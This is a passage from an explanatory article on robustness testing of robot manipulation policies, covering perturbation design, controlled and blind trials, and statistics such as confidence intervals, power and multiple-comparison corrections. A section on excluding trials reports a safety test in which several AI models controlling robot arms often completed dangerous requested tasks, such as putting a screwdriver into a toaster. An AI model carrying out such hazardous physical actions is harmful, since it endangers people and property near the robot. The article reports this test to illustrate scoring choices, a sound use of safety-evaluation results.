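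The second study used ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot, for longer and more delicate jobs such as folding a dress. It covered 17 base tasks and 68 perturbations on seven axes, and scored partial progress instead of full success. The policies were a diffusion policy (a type of network that generates movements by gradually removing noise), a reimplementation of π0, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device. The Google model did best throughout. For example, it handled instructions translated into another language, while the other two failed almost entirely. The poor language results in BridgeV2-★, which tested three models from 2024, therefore do not hold for every VLA. The study ran only 390 trials across 85 conditions and three policies, an average of about one and a half trials per policy in each condition, so only the totals by axis mean much.

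The choice of axes depends partly on whether results on one predict results on another. In BridgeV2-★, models that did well on one visual axis tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.84. Between semantic axes, the correlation was −0.07. These figures come from only a handful of models, but they suggest that a good score on rephrased instructions is weak evidence that the robot understands "the object in the sink".

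Gao and colleagues recommend that researchers give purely visual changes, except camera changes, less priority because policies already handle them better. A tester should instead choose changes based on the robot's operating range. Tests of a warehouse robot that only receives ten fixed sentences can skip most of the semantic axes, but they should include lighting if the warehouse has skylights, even if policies handle lighting well on average.

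### One change at a time, or several

★-Gen changes one thing at a time, so that a drop in success has one likely cause. Real rooms differ in many ways at once, and an unseen home changes nearly everything, but combinations of changes are hard to test because there are so many. With seven factors and three settings for each, changing one factor at a time takes 15 conditions (the base task plus two alternatives for each factor), while testing every combination takes 3⁷ = 2,187.

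A compromise from software testing is to include every pair of settings at least once. In this example, a well-designed list can cover every pair in 12 conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* recommends measuring this kind of coverage to find rare cases that lead to failures. The list would catch a robot that handles dim light and dark plates separately but not together. However, when the robot fails in one of the 12 conditions, the tester doesn't know which of the seven settings caused the failure and has to run follow-up trials.

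The effects of single changes sometimes predict the effects of combined changes well enough. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0 on three table-top tasks and ran it once in every feasible combination of 121 object positions, three table heights and three camera views. This took 2,331 trials of about a minute each, or 39 hours. Two changes together lowered the score by roughly the sum of the drops from each change alone.

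The smaller set of combined changes in BridgeV2-★ gave a similar result. Gao and colleagues tested six pairs of changes, such as distractors plus an orange plate, with 15 trials per pair. If the losses from the separate changes added up, the three main models would be expected to succeed in 35 of the 90 trials, but they succeeded in 45. The combinations were therefore no worse than the separate changes predicted, although so few trials provide only weak evidence. All six pairs also combined changes from the same category, so they don't show what happens when, say, a moved camera is combined with a new instruction.

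It makes sense to start with single changes and then add the combinations that the site will actually produce, such as low evening light with a full table. If around 100 trials are feasible, software can help choose them. Liao and colleagues simulated such a test by replaying their recorded results. A statistical model used the results from 30 random conditions to estimate the robot's score in all the others, then repeatedly picked the condition expected to be most informative. This method typically reached the best accuracy of random selection with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100.

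### How large a change

A finding that a policy is sensitive to camera position means little unless we know how far the camera moved. Liao and colleagues found that object position mattered most, camera view slightly less, and table height least. But the objects moved by about 15 cm and the camera by about 76 cm, while the table height changed by only 2.5 cm. They warn that the policy would have looked insensitive to object position too if the shift had been small enough. The new table height was also between the two heights used in training. The ranking could easily have been different if the table had been 15 cm lower.

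Gao and colleagues do not grade the severity of their perturbations. They considered measuring how far each one departs from the base task, for instance by comparing numerical summaries of images and sentences or by aligning two movements in time, but left this to future work because such distances are hard to define. Their list therefore includes entries such as a carrot "slightly farther from robot" and a "new camera pose", which another laboratory would have to estimate from photographs.

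Measuring changes in physical units solves most of this problem for a single factor. A tester can choose one level well inside the operating range, one at its edge and one beyond it, for example by moving the camera 1, 2 and 5 cm. Suppose two policies both fail at 5 cm, but one works at 2 cm and the other fails at 1 cm. A test at 5 cm alone would rate them equal, although only the first meets the 2 cm limit in the table-clearing example. The level beyond the edge is useful when every policy passes inside the range, because it shows which policies have more margin.

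The tester should also save a few camera frames from each condition, because the policy's input may change much less than the environment does, as in Cowling's dim-light test.

Severity levels for different factors remain hard to compare, since centimetres of camera movement can't be converted into lux. The operating range gives the best common scale, because "at the edge of what the customer expects" means the same for every row of the table, even if the units differ.

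### When the training data is vast or secret

To call a condition out-of-distribution, a tester has to know what the training data contains. Gao and colleagues made sure the training data covered their baseline by recording demonstrations in the test scene, 10 for each of the carrot and knife tasks and 50 for each of the other two. They then trained the models further on a mix of these and the original data. During testing, they periodically compared the live camera image with the demonstrations and adjusted the scene when it had drifted. The publicly released OpenVLA succeeded in 5 of 10 trials on the carrot and knife base tasks without the extra training, and in 8 of 10 with it. A tester using the released model unchanged would have measured every perturbation against a baseline that was already under a distribution shift.

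A drawback of this method is that it tests a retrained copy rather than the policy that a customer receives. Retraining also puts the base task inside the training distribution but doesn't guarantee that the perturbation is outside it, since an orange plate may appear somewhere in the original dataset.

If the training data is open, testers can look for gaps in it. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues propose comparing two datasets by the combinations of factors each covers. A dataset might include dim kitchens and high tables but no dim kitchen with a high table. Testers would miss this gap if they checked light level and table height separately, so they need to count pairs. Someone first has to label the recordings by both factors, which is a lot of work for a large dataset. Labeling a random sample would at least show what is common.

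Evaluators often cannot search the training data because, as Liao and colleagues note, developers do not usually release it along with their policies. For models trained on web-scale data, even access might not show whether a test condition is new. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, argues that the boundary between in- and out-of-distribution data becomes ill-defined at that scale. The older approach was to test on a category of object absent from training, but nobody can verify that a category is absent from a large part of the internet.

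A policy can also fail under conditions that appear in its training data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a condition may fall within the training distribution but have too little data around it for the policy to be reliable. Performance can also vary between equally represented conditions. Liao and colleagues recorded the same number of demonstrations at two table heights, and the policy did much worse on the lower table.

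When the training data is secret, testers can't verify that a condition is "out-of-distribution", so it is more honest to avoid the term and report how, and by how much, each condition differs from the base task. This loses little if the test is meant to show whether the robot works in its operating range, because the customer cares whether the robot fails, not whether the training data included the condition. If the test is meant to show that the robot can handle something new, the tester can make an object after the model's release, such as a 3D-printed cup with an odd handle. The training data cannot have included that exact cup, although it may have included similar ones.

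### What the taxonomy leaves out

Gao and colleagues limit ★-Gen to single changes and short tasks. For example, it has no axis for doing the steps of a long job in a different order, although the ALOHA 2 study applied the existing axes to longer jobs. They consider the seven categories complete for policies that work with images, instructions and movements, but a policy with touch sensors would need more categories. They describe the 22 axes, a human grouping of problems from the literature, as subjective and open to additions.

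People also choose the individual perturbations, which can introduce the same selection bias as in improvised tests. As a first step toward reducing this bias, the team built a demonstration in which a vision-language model looks at a photograph of the base task and suggests changes for a given axis. The demonstration covers five axes so far, but the team chose the BridgeV2-★ trial conditions by hand.

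★-Gen's largest omission is changes that happen during a task. The visual label depends on the first image and the instruction is fixed from the start, so ★-Gen only describes tasks that begin differently. If someone takes the plate away after the gripper has closed on the carrot, the starting scene and the instruction are the same as in the base task, so no axis covers the change. The axes also leave out people, except as people who give instructions. None involves a bystander, a hand in the workspace or a second person who gives a conflicting order.

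The tester has to fill these gaps by drawing on the operating range. For the table-clearing robot, the tester might add a customer who takes back a cup as the robot reaches for it, a sleeve that covers the camera for two seconds, and a child who leans on the table. As with improvised disturbances, the tester should decide in advance when each event will happen and how the robot should respond.

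## Running controlled trials on the physical robot

Two trials meant to differ only in the cup or the lighting usually differ in other ways too. The object may start two centimetres further left, the gripper pads may have worn smooth, or the operator may wait longer before giving up. In a controlled trial, experimenters keep everything except the policy or the change under test as equal as they can, so that a difference in success probably comes from what they varied.

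A detailed public example is the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. Barreiros, Beaulieu, Bhat and colleagues have since published the study in *Science Robotics*, and the accompanying data files from April 2026 list results trial by trial. The team wanted to know whether training on many tasks makes a robot better and more robust at each one. They compared three kinds of policy:

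- Single-task policies learned one task from scratch.
- Pretrained policies learned from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks.
- Fine-tuned policies had the same pretraining, followed by extra training on the demonstrations for one task.

The physical tests used two robot arms mounted at a table. Three tasks were short: putting a kiwi in the centre of the table, turning a mug the right way up, and pushing a coaster to a mug. Five were long, including coring and slicing an apple and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel. Each combination of task, policy and condition got 50 physical trials, about 1,800 in all. In simulation, each combination got about 200 trials, more than 47,000 in all.

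### Two changes to the physical setup

For the first change, the team swapped in at least five unfamiliar versions of each important object and added different amounts of clutter. They tried to buy items that did not appear in the training data. The size of this change differed between tasks, because the new mugs varied in colour, texture and shape, while kiwis all look similar.

In the second change, they kept the objects and starting positions but moved the task to a different robot station. The stations were nominally the same, but their cameras and arms were arranged differently. None of the task's demonstrations came from the new station, so a single-task policy had no training data from it. However, the pretraining data came from all nine of the institute's physical stations, so the other policies had probably been trained on other tasks at that station. The test therefore shows whether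 pretraining helps a policy move between familiar robots, but not how well it would work on a robot absent from its training data.

The Toyota team chose these changes after informally trying many others on earlier models. They picked ones that were easy to set up and avoided any that made the robot fail from many starting positions. This makes sense for a comparison, because nobody can rank two policies that both fail every time. But it also means that readers can learn little from the drops in success about how the robots would cope with harder changes.

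### Matching the starting positions

Each task had a fixed set of 50 starting positions per condition. To recreate one, the operator moved the objects until the live camera image matched the picture of the desired scene beneath it. Software corrected for the different camera angles at different stations. The correction assumed that everything lay flat on the table, so tall objects looked badly distorted, which sometimes confused the operators.

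Even with the overlay, operators sometimes put an object in the wrong place, chose a similar but incorrect one, or forgot one in a crowded scene. Soft objects, food and liquids were especially hard to reset. A sliced apple can't be reset, so 50 trials for each of two policies could require 100 apples, and no two would be identical.

Matching is worth this effort because some starting positions are much harder than others. If one policy happens to get more mugs at the edge of the arm's reach, it will score lower than an equally good policy. Testing every policy on the same 50 positions mostly removes this kind of luck.

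### Random order and blind operators

The team organised the trials in bundles. Each bundle tests every policy once from the same starting position, in random order. The operator restores the scene after each trial. With three policies, a task needs 150 trials per condition.

The order of trials can make equally good policies look different. Suppose two policies both succeed in 70% of morning trials and 50% of afternoon trials because the sun reaches the table after lunch. A tester who runs one policy in the morning and the other in the afternoon will measure a difference of 20 percentage points. If the trials are run in bundles, both policies get a mixture of morning and afternoon trials and end up near 60%.

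These bundles make comparisons between policies fair. A robustness drop compares two conditions, though, so a tester who mainly wants to measure the drop should put both conditions in the same bundle. For two policies and one change, the bundle has four trials: each policy runs once with the old mug and once with the new one. If the change is a different station, one robot can't alternate between the conditions, but the two stations can run at the same time.

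The operators also did not know which policy was running. This matters because they make many small decisions, such as how carefully to line up the mug and how long to let a struggling robot continue, and someone who hopes the new policy will do better may unintentionally be slightly more patient with it.

Blinding in a robustness test hides which policy is running, but the operator can still see that the mug is new and may expect a failure. Policies can also have recognisable behaviours, such as pausing before they move, which an operator who runs dozens of trials will start to notice. Giving the policies new random code names in every bundle helps, because an operator who recognises "policy B" in one bundle can't use that name to identify it in the next.

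### When a trial ends

A robot that keeps trying may eventually succeed, so the success rate depends on how long the tester waits. Toyota's operators stopped a physical trial only when the robot had succeeded, behaved dangerously, or made no progress for a while (including by repeating the same motions). The simulator, by contrast, stopped every trial at a fixed time limit. The team later recalculated the physical results for two tasks as if the simulator's limit had applied:

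| Physical success rate | Kiwi, operator stops | Kiwi, fixed limit | Mug, operator stops | Mug, fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | 44% | 20% | 84% | 46% |
| Pretrained only | 20% | 4% | 56% | 28% |
| Fine-tuned | 82% | 70% | 88% | 50% |

The fixed limit lowered some scores by almost 40 points, more than many real changes to the environment would. It also changed how the policies compared. On the kiwi task, the fine-tuned policy's success rate was almost twice the single-task policy's under the operators' rule and three and a half times as high under the fixed limit.

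Either rule works, but the tester has to choose one before the first trial and use it in every condition. If the time limit is tight, a policy that merely slows down in dim light will seem to fail there. If the customer needs a table cleared within two minutes, two minutes is a sensible limit. Otherwise it is best to allow plenty of time and record how long each success took, so that a stricter limit can be applied to the data later without rerunning the trials.

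The definition of success needs the same care. The pretrained and fine-tuned policies sometimes did the wrong task before the requested one. Patient operators gave them time to do this, which partly explains their higher scores without the fixed limit. In a kitchen, a robot that moves the wrong mug before fetching the right one might not count as successful, so the criterion should specify which extra actions are acceptable as well as what the final scene must look like.

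### Scoring partial progress

Robots often fail at long tasks, and a plain success rate is the same for a robot that drops the last spoon as for one that never moves. For these tasks, the Toyota team wrote rubrics, lists of yes-or-no questions that the operator answers while watching the robot. The score is the share of milestones the robot reached. Setting a breakfast tray has 12 milestones, such as opening the cabinet, placing the bowl on the tray and pouring the cereal.

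Rubrics can reveal differences that success rates miss. Across five long physical tasks, the fine-tuned policies were statistically better than the single-task policies on two tasks when measured by success rate, but on four when measured by milestones. The single-task policy never completed the breakfast tray, so its success rate was zero regardless of how much of the task it had done.

However, a milestone score gives every step the same weight. In the apple rubric, 6 of the 14 milestones concern wiping the knife and putting it and the cloth away, so a robot that cores and slices the apple perfectly and then stops scores 57%. Rubrics can also favour one way of doing a task. The team point out that their simulated milestones strongly reflect the task designer's intended strategy, so a robot that reaches the goal another way may miss some of them. It makes sense to report the full success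 rate first and use the milestones to see where the robot fails, especially when conditions change. For example, if every trial with a new mug ends at the grasp, the developer knows to work on grasping.

To check the scoring, the team had other people review about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical trials, including some from earlier rounds that were left out of the final results. The reviewers disagreed with the original operators on success in 2.3% of cases and on individual rubric questions in 6.3%, which suggests that partial progress is harder to judge than success. In a set of 50 trials, a 2.3% error rate amounts to about one mislabelled trial, which could affect a 4-point gap in success rate but matters little for a 30-point gap. The team also compared each recorded success with the rubric answers and corrected five trials.

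Having a second person score the trials takes little extra work if the cameras were recording. Ideally, the second scorer works only from the video and cannot see the first scorer's answers. If the two often disagree about the same question, the question is probably ambiguous and needs rewriting before more trials take place.

### What the comparison found

In simulation, the fine-tuned policies beat the single-task ones on more tasks after a shift (10 of 16) than under nominal conditions (3 of 16). The physical trials show this pattern less clearly. The fine-tuned policies were better on two of three short tasks under nominal conditions and in two of five comparisons under the physical changes (two tasks on a new station and three with new objects). When the team pooled the tasks, the fine-tuned policies were ahead in every physical condition, so the overall advantage is real, but the individual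 comparisons don't show it growing after a shift. Those comparisons were also less likely to detect a modest difference, because they used 50 trials per combination instead of 200.

Pretrained policies that were not fine-tuned did not show the same benefit. In eight physical comparisons with single-task policies, under nominal and changed conditions, they performed worse in three and were statistically indistinguishable in five.

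Some fine-tuned policies were also exceptions. On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in only 33.5% of nominal trials, compared with 68.5% for the single-task policy. In 89 of 200 trials, the robot did not leave its starting pose before time ran out. A likely cause is that some demonstrations began with the arm still, because the person was slow to start or the recording began before the controls had loaded. The team found that policies trained on such recordings had trouble starting to move. They removed these still moments from the simulated fine-tuning data but not from the pretraining data.

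The freezing did not occur after the shift. A robustness drop calculated for this task would therefore be misleading, because an unrelated fault had lowered the baseline. In the shifted condition, the fine-tuned policy was worse than the single-task policy at a different task, stacking plates, and the team could not find a systematic cause in the recordings.

After the evaluation, the team also discovered a programming error that had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. Repeating the physical trials would have cost too much, so they tested a corrected policy in simulation. It performed about the same under nominal conditions and better under the shift. The published results may therefore understate how much pretraining can improve robustness. Testing only under nominal conditions could easily have made the error seem harmless.

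### Blind comparisons in many laboratories

Toyota's protocol controls the scene tightly, but it covers only eight physical tasks on one type of robot. *RoboArena* (2025) instead lets evaluators in a distributed network choose their own tasks and surroundings. They run two policies on each task without knowing which is which, then say which did better. The paper reports more than 600 such comparisons across seven policies.

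A statistical model then turns the preferences into a ranking. A common choice for this kind of data is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength. If policy A has strength a and policy B has strength b, the probability that an evaluator prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

With strengths of 3 and 1, for example, A should win 75% of the comparisons. The software finds the strengths that best fit all the results, so it can rank two policies that were rarely compared directly, as long as both were compared with some of the same other policies. This helps because seven policies form 21 pairs, so 600 comparisons would average fewer than 30 per pair.

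The main benefit of using a network of evaluators is that they test policies with a wider variety of tables, objects and instructions than any single laboratory would think of. A policy's developers also can't restrict the test to scenes that suit it. Both policies in a pair face the same task, so a hard scene doesn't favour either one. *RoboArena* found that this method ranked existing policies more accurately than conventional centralised evaluation.

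A customer can't tell from a ranking whether the robot works. If A succeeds in only 20% of trials and B in 5%, A will still win most of the comparisons that have a winner. There is also no base task, so nobody can calculate a robustness drop. If B loses in a dim kitchen with a high counter, the result doesn't show whether the light, the counter or something else caused the loss.

A network of blind comparisons is probably the better way to choose between several general-purpose policies, because it samples far more of the situations they might meet. A tester deciding whether one policy can handle a particular café needs controlled trials within that café's operating range. The tester can also combine the two methods when a policy unexpectedly loses a comparison in another laboratory, by recreating the scene and changing one factor at a time to find the cause.

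### What goes wrong during a long test

A few hundred trials take days or weeks, and the setup rarely stays the same for that long. Someone bumps a camera, the daylight changes with the weather, and the rubber on the gripper wears down until cups slip. Running the trials in random order spreads these problems across the policies, but they still add noise and can make every policy look worse than it is.

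Electronics can also change with age. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of position. A tester who ran one policy on an older robot and another on a newer one could have mistaken this fault for a difference between the policies.

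The software around a policy can affect trial results as much as the hardware. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a physical test by the benchmarking company Robocurve, in which GPT-6 Astra had to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With modified software that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes. If a laboratory installed such an update between the nominal trials and those under changed conditions, the new conditions might seem to have improved the robot's performance.

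Most of these problems are easy to catch if someone looks for them regularly:

| Problem | Precaution |
|---|---|
| A camera moves | Compare the live image with a reference picture before each bundle |
| Daylight varies | Close the blinds, or log a light reading for each bundle |
| The gripper wears | Replace the pads after a fixed number of trials |
| Software changes | Freeze every version until the last trial is over |
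| The operator helps | Count any touch of the robot or objects as a failure, and log it |

The Toyota team calibrated cameras and robots every week and marked grid lines on the tables to compare object positions. It also helps to run one old, well-understood policy at the start of each day. If it usually succeeds in nine trials out of ten and one day succeeds in only four, the tester should inspect the robot before continuing. Ten trials won't reveal a small drift, but they can catch a large problem before it ruins a week of testing.

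Help from operators is the hardest problem to spot in the results. Straightening a cup that is about to fall takes a second and may feel like tidying up, but it makes the robot look more robust than it is, because the robot needs such help most when something has changed. If the operator has to intervene for safety, the trial should end there and count as a failure.

### Which trials to leave out

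Some trials end for reasons that seem unrelated to the policy, such as a power cut or an overheated motor. Including these trials can change the score, so the tester has to write down whether they count before seeing any results.

Robocurve's RoboHarm test from September 2026 is a useful example because the company published all 300 trials. Three AI models controlled the same type of arms in five dangerous tasks, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster, and each model attempted each task 20 times. According to ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku*, human reviewers used the video and transcript to sort each trial into one of five categories, from a refusal on safety grounds to a completed task. The test measured whether the models would refuse, but robustness tests involve the same problem of deciding what to exclude.

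In 25 of the 300 trials, an arm overheated and the trial ended. Robocurve kept these trials, and counted 22 of them as failed attempts. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* gives the completion rates with and without them:

| Model | Completed, of all 100 trials | Of attempted trials | Of attempts without overheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 6% | 8.5% (6 of 71) | 10.2% (6 of 59) |
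| Claude Fable 5.1 | 34% | 42.5% (34 of 80) | 44.4% (32 of 72) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 61.9% (60 of 97) | 64.5% (60 of 93) |

The counts in the last column are reconstructed from the published percentages and the total of 22 failed attempts. They imply that Fable had already completed the task in two of the trials with overheating, so excluding all of those trials also removes successes.

For Astra, overheating changed the result by less than three points. Leaving out trials that the model did not attempt had a larger effect on Fable, raising its rate from 34% to 42.5%. Readers can't tell from a percentage alone which denominator the tester used, so the counts should always appear next to it.

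Overheating also ended about 17% of MolmoAct2's attempts but only 4% of Astra's. If MolmoAct2 strained the motors, for instance by pressing against the table, the overheating resulted from its behaviour and should count as a failure. If the arm was still hot from the previous trial, the laboratory was at fault. Logging the motor temperature at the start of each trial would help distinguish these causes, and a cooling break between trials would prevent most overheating caused by leftover heat.

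When the cause is unclear, a tester can calculate the score twice, once counting every doubtful trial as a failure and once counting them all as successes. For Astra, the score ranges from 60 of 97 (62%) to 64 of 97 (66%), so the doubtful trials have little effect on it. For MolmoAct2, it ranges from 6 of 71 (8%) to 18 of 71 (25%), which is too wide to support a precise claim.

A reasonable rule is to exclude a trial only if something outside the policy's control went wrong, such as the operator putting out the wrong mug. Someone who doesn't know the outcome should make that decision. The tester then repeats the whole bundle, because a single policy's trial repeated alone would run under different conditions from the others. Data lost by accident is usually less of a problem. The Toyota team lost 104 simulated trials, about 0.2% of the total, for reasons such as failed uploads to cloud storage,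 which probably had nothing to do with whether the robot succeeded.

The 89 trials in which Toyota's robot never left its starting pose count as failures, because the policy was running and had the same chance to act as the others. Excluding them as technical faults would raise the policy's success rate from 33.5% to about 60%.

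## How many trials are needed, and how to compare the scores

Even in perfectly controlled trials, results vary by chance. A policy with a true success rate of 80% (its rate over endlessly many trials in the same conditions) will complete six or fewer of ten trials about one time in eight. Before booking the robot, a tester should therefore calculate how large a drop in success rate chance alone could produce.

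*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) urged researchers to add statistical analysis to their success rates, but few have. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 recent papers on VLAs and found that the papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none gave a confidence interval.

### How uncertain one success rate is

A confidence interval is a range of true success rates that are compatible with the results. The exact version, named after Clopper and Pearson, comes directly from the probabilities of success and failure. For k successes in n trials, the 95% limits are:

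- lower limit: the true rate at which k or more successes would have a 2.5% probability
- upper limit: the true rate at which k or fewer successes would have a 2.5% probability

For 7 successes in 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 35% to 93%. For k successes in n trials, the spreadsheet formula for the lower limit is BETA.INV(0.025, k, n−k+1), and the formula for the upper limit is BETA.INV(0.975, k+1, n−k). The exceptions are that the lower limit is 0% if every trial failed and the upper limit is 100% if every trial succeeded. Over many tests, at least 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.

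More trials narrow the interval, but slowly. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* gives the example of a robot that succeeds in 90% of its trials. With 70 trials (63 successes), the interval is 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 trials, about fifteen times as many, the interval is 88.0% to 91.8%, a quarter as wide.

Other formulas give slightly different limits. A table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives the Wilson interval for 7 out of 10 as 40% to 89%. It is narrower because it is designed for 95% coverage on average and can fall below that for some true rates. The earlier bound for a clean run also differs because it puts the whole 5% chance of error at one end. Readers can compare intervals only if the tester says which method produced them.

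A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each success rate was before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the updated distribution is:

Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1)

With a uniform prior, 7 successes in 10 trials give a Beta(8, 4) posterior for the robot's true success rate, and its middle 95% runs from 39% to 89%. Given that prior, there is an 89% probability that the true rate is above 50%, but only a 16% probability that it is above 80%. A confidence interval doesn't give such probabilities.

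The drawback is that the prior influences estimates from small samples. The distribution's average is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 67% for 7 successes in 10 trials. Toyota's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* plots these distributions and notes that the single-task policy appears to have a success rate above zero on the breakfast tray task, even though it failed every trial. With 50 failures in 50 trials, the average is 1/52, or about 2%. After a few hundred trials, the prior hardly matters.

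All these calculations assume that trials are independent. Trials that share a home, an operator or lighting conditions tend to have similar results, so the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

### How many trials it takes to detect a drop

The Toyota team warn that comparing two conditions by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap can mislead. Suppose a robot succeeds in 63 of 70 nominal trials and 52 of 70 in dim light. The intervals, about 81% to 96% and 62% to 84%, overlap. But a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of 1% to 3%, depending on the version of the test. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the light had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%, so this difference is significant even though the intervals overlap.

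The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a drop of a given size. To have 80% power at the 5% level, the number of trials in each condition must be about:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates in the two conditions and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 90% to 70%, p̄ is 0.8 and the sum is:

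n = (1.96 × 0.566 + 0.84 × 0.548)² / 0.2² ≈ 62

| Fall in success rate | Trials needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 20 |
| 90% to 60% | 32 |
| 90% to 70% | 62 |
| 90% to 80% | 199 |
| 90% to 85% | 686 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly three times as many trials. The number also depends on the starting success rate, because results vary most when the rate is near 50%. Detecting a fall from 60% to 40% takes 97 trials per condition, compared with 62 for a fall from 90% to 70%. The formula is an approximation, so the smallest numbers in the table are rough.

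Most published tests are too small to detect anything but a very large drop in success. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviewed 113 methods for controlling robot hands. Among the 39 papers that reported how many real trials they ran per condition, the median was 15 and the most common number was 10. With 10 trials per condition and a nominal success rate of 90%, a test has 80% power only if success falls by almost 60 percentage points. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task.

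A tester who can't run more trials should at least report the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) does this for two mobile robots, using a looser 10% significance level. On doors, the robots' scores differed by 53 points, well above the detectable difference of 33. On drawers, they differed by 24 points and the detectable difference was 23, so the conclusion that one robot is better only just holds. In some small subsets of the drawer scenes, the worse robot scored higher.

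### Pairing trials by starting position

The formula above treats the two sets of trials as unrelated. If both conditions use the same starting positions, as in the bundles described earlier, the tester can compare the two trials from each position, so differences in difficulty between positions no longer add noise.

Here is a made-up result for 50 starting positions:

| | Success under the change | Failure under the change |
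|---|---|---|
| **Nominal success** | 30 | 9 |
| **Nominal failure** | 1 | 10 |

The nominal success rate is 39 out of 50 (78%) and the changed rate is 31 out of 50 (62%). The drop is (9 − 1)/50, or 16 points, the same calculation that *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) uses for its paired trials. Only the ten pairs with different outcomes provide evidence about the change. If it had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to one is:

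p = 2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 2%

This is McNemar's test, which *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) applied to trials on a physical robot. An unpaired test of the same 100 trials gives a p-value of about 8%, so it would miss the drop.

Pairing helps less when the policy behaves randomly. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) reports two runs of the same policy from the same 64 random seeds, in which 18 of the 64 pairs of trials had different outcomes. A tester therefore can't attribute any single failure to the change being tested just because the nominal trial from that position succeeded. With 18 differing pairs, the split would have to be at least 14 to 4 to be significant.

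Even with pairing, very small drops take many trials to detect. Arkhangelskiy estimates that detecting a five-point difference requires 600 to 1,500 pairs for each combination of policy and object.

### Testing many changes at once

Each test at the 5% level has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm. If a tester tries twelve harmless changes with a separate test for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

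The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With twelve tests, a drop counts only if its p-value is below 0.42%, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. The stricter threshold requires more trials, so detecting a fall from 90% to 70% takes about 109 per condition instead of 62.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never detects fewer drops. The tester sorts the 12 p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/12, the next with 5%/11, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. If the two smallest are 0.30% and 0.44%, only the first is significant under Bonferroni's method, which uses a limit of 0.42% for every p-value, but both are significant under Holm's, because its second limit is 0.45%.

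The Toyota team corrected for comparing several policies on a task, but not for testing many tasks. If each of the 16 simulated tasks had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 56%, though the expected number would be only 0.8. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the fine-tuned policies' advantage on 10 of the 16 tasks after a shift, but it could more easily explain one of their three wins under nominal conditions.

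When there are many conditions, a letter display makes the results easier to read. Conditions that share a letter are ones that the test could not tell apart. This invented example assumes 100 trials per condition and a Bonferroni correction for all six pairs:

| Condition | Success rate | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 90% | a |
| Dim light | 82% | ab |
| Distractors | 74% | b |
| Camera moved 5 cm | 20% | c |

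Distractors clearly lower the success rate, but the results for dim light are consistent with both no effect and an effect as large as that of the distractors. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) used this kind of letter display for 11 kinds of change to a simulated robot's setup and needed seven letters.

A shared letter doesn't prove that a change is harmless, because a small test can miss a large drop. *LIBERO-RIG* points out that a claim of harmlessness needs its own evidence. One way to provide it is to calculate a confidence interval for the drop and check that it excludes any drop large enough to matter. If the robot succeeds in 27 of 30 trials in both conditions, the drop could still be as large as 15 points. If it succeeds in 180 of 200 trials in both, the drop could be at most about 6 points, which rules out a 10-point drop.

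The same caution applies to rankings of policies. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 5,106 RoboArena trials of seven policies, allowing a 10% chance of any error in the ranking. Its method identified the two weakest policies but could not separate the other five. Bradley–Terry models, including the version behind the RoboArena leaderboard, put all seven in a definite order, which changed as more data came in. A customer who chose the top-ranked policy over the fourth would have been relying on a difference that the trials did not establish.

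AnyRank also needed up to 50% fewer physical trials than methods based on the Bonferroni correction. AnyRank gives each pair of policies a share of the allowed error and, once it has decided a pair, moves that pair's share to the undecided pairs.

### Stopping early without fooling yourself

An ordinary significance test is valid only if the tester fixes the number of trials in advance and tests once. A tester who planned 50 trials with a new mug therefore can't stop after the robot fails the first eight and still rely on the test. If a tester checks the p-value ten times during a long test and stops as soon as it drops below 5%, the chance of a false alarm for a harmless change is about 19%, because each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Adding trials after a disappointing result and testing again also raises the false alarm rate.

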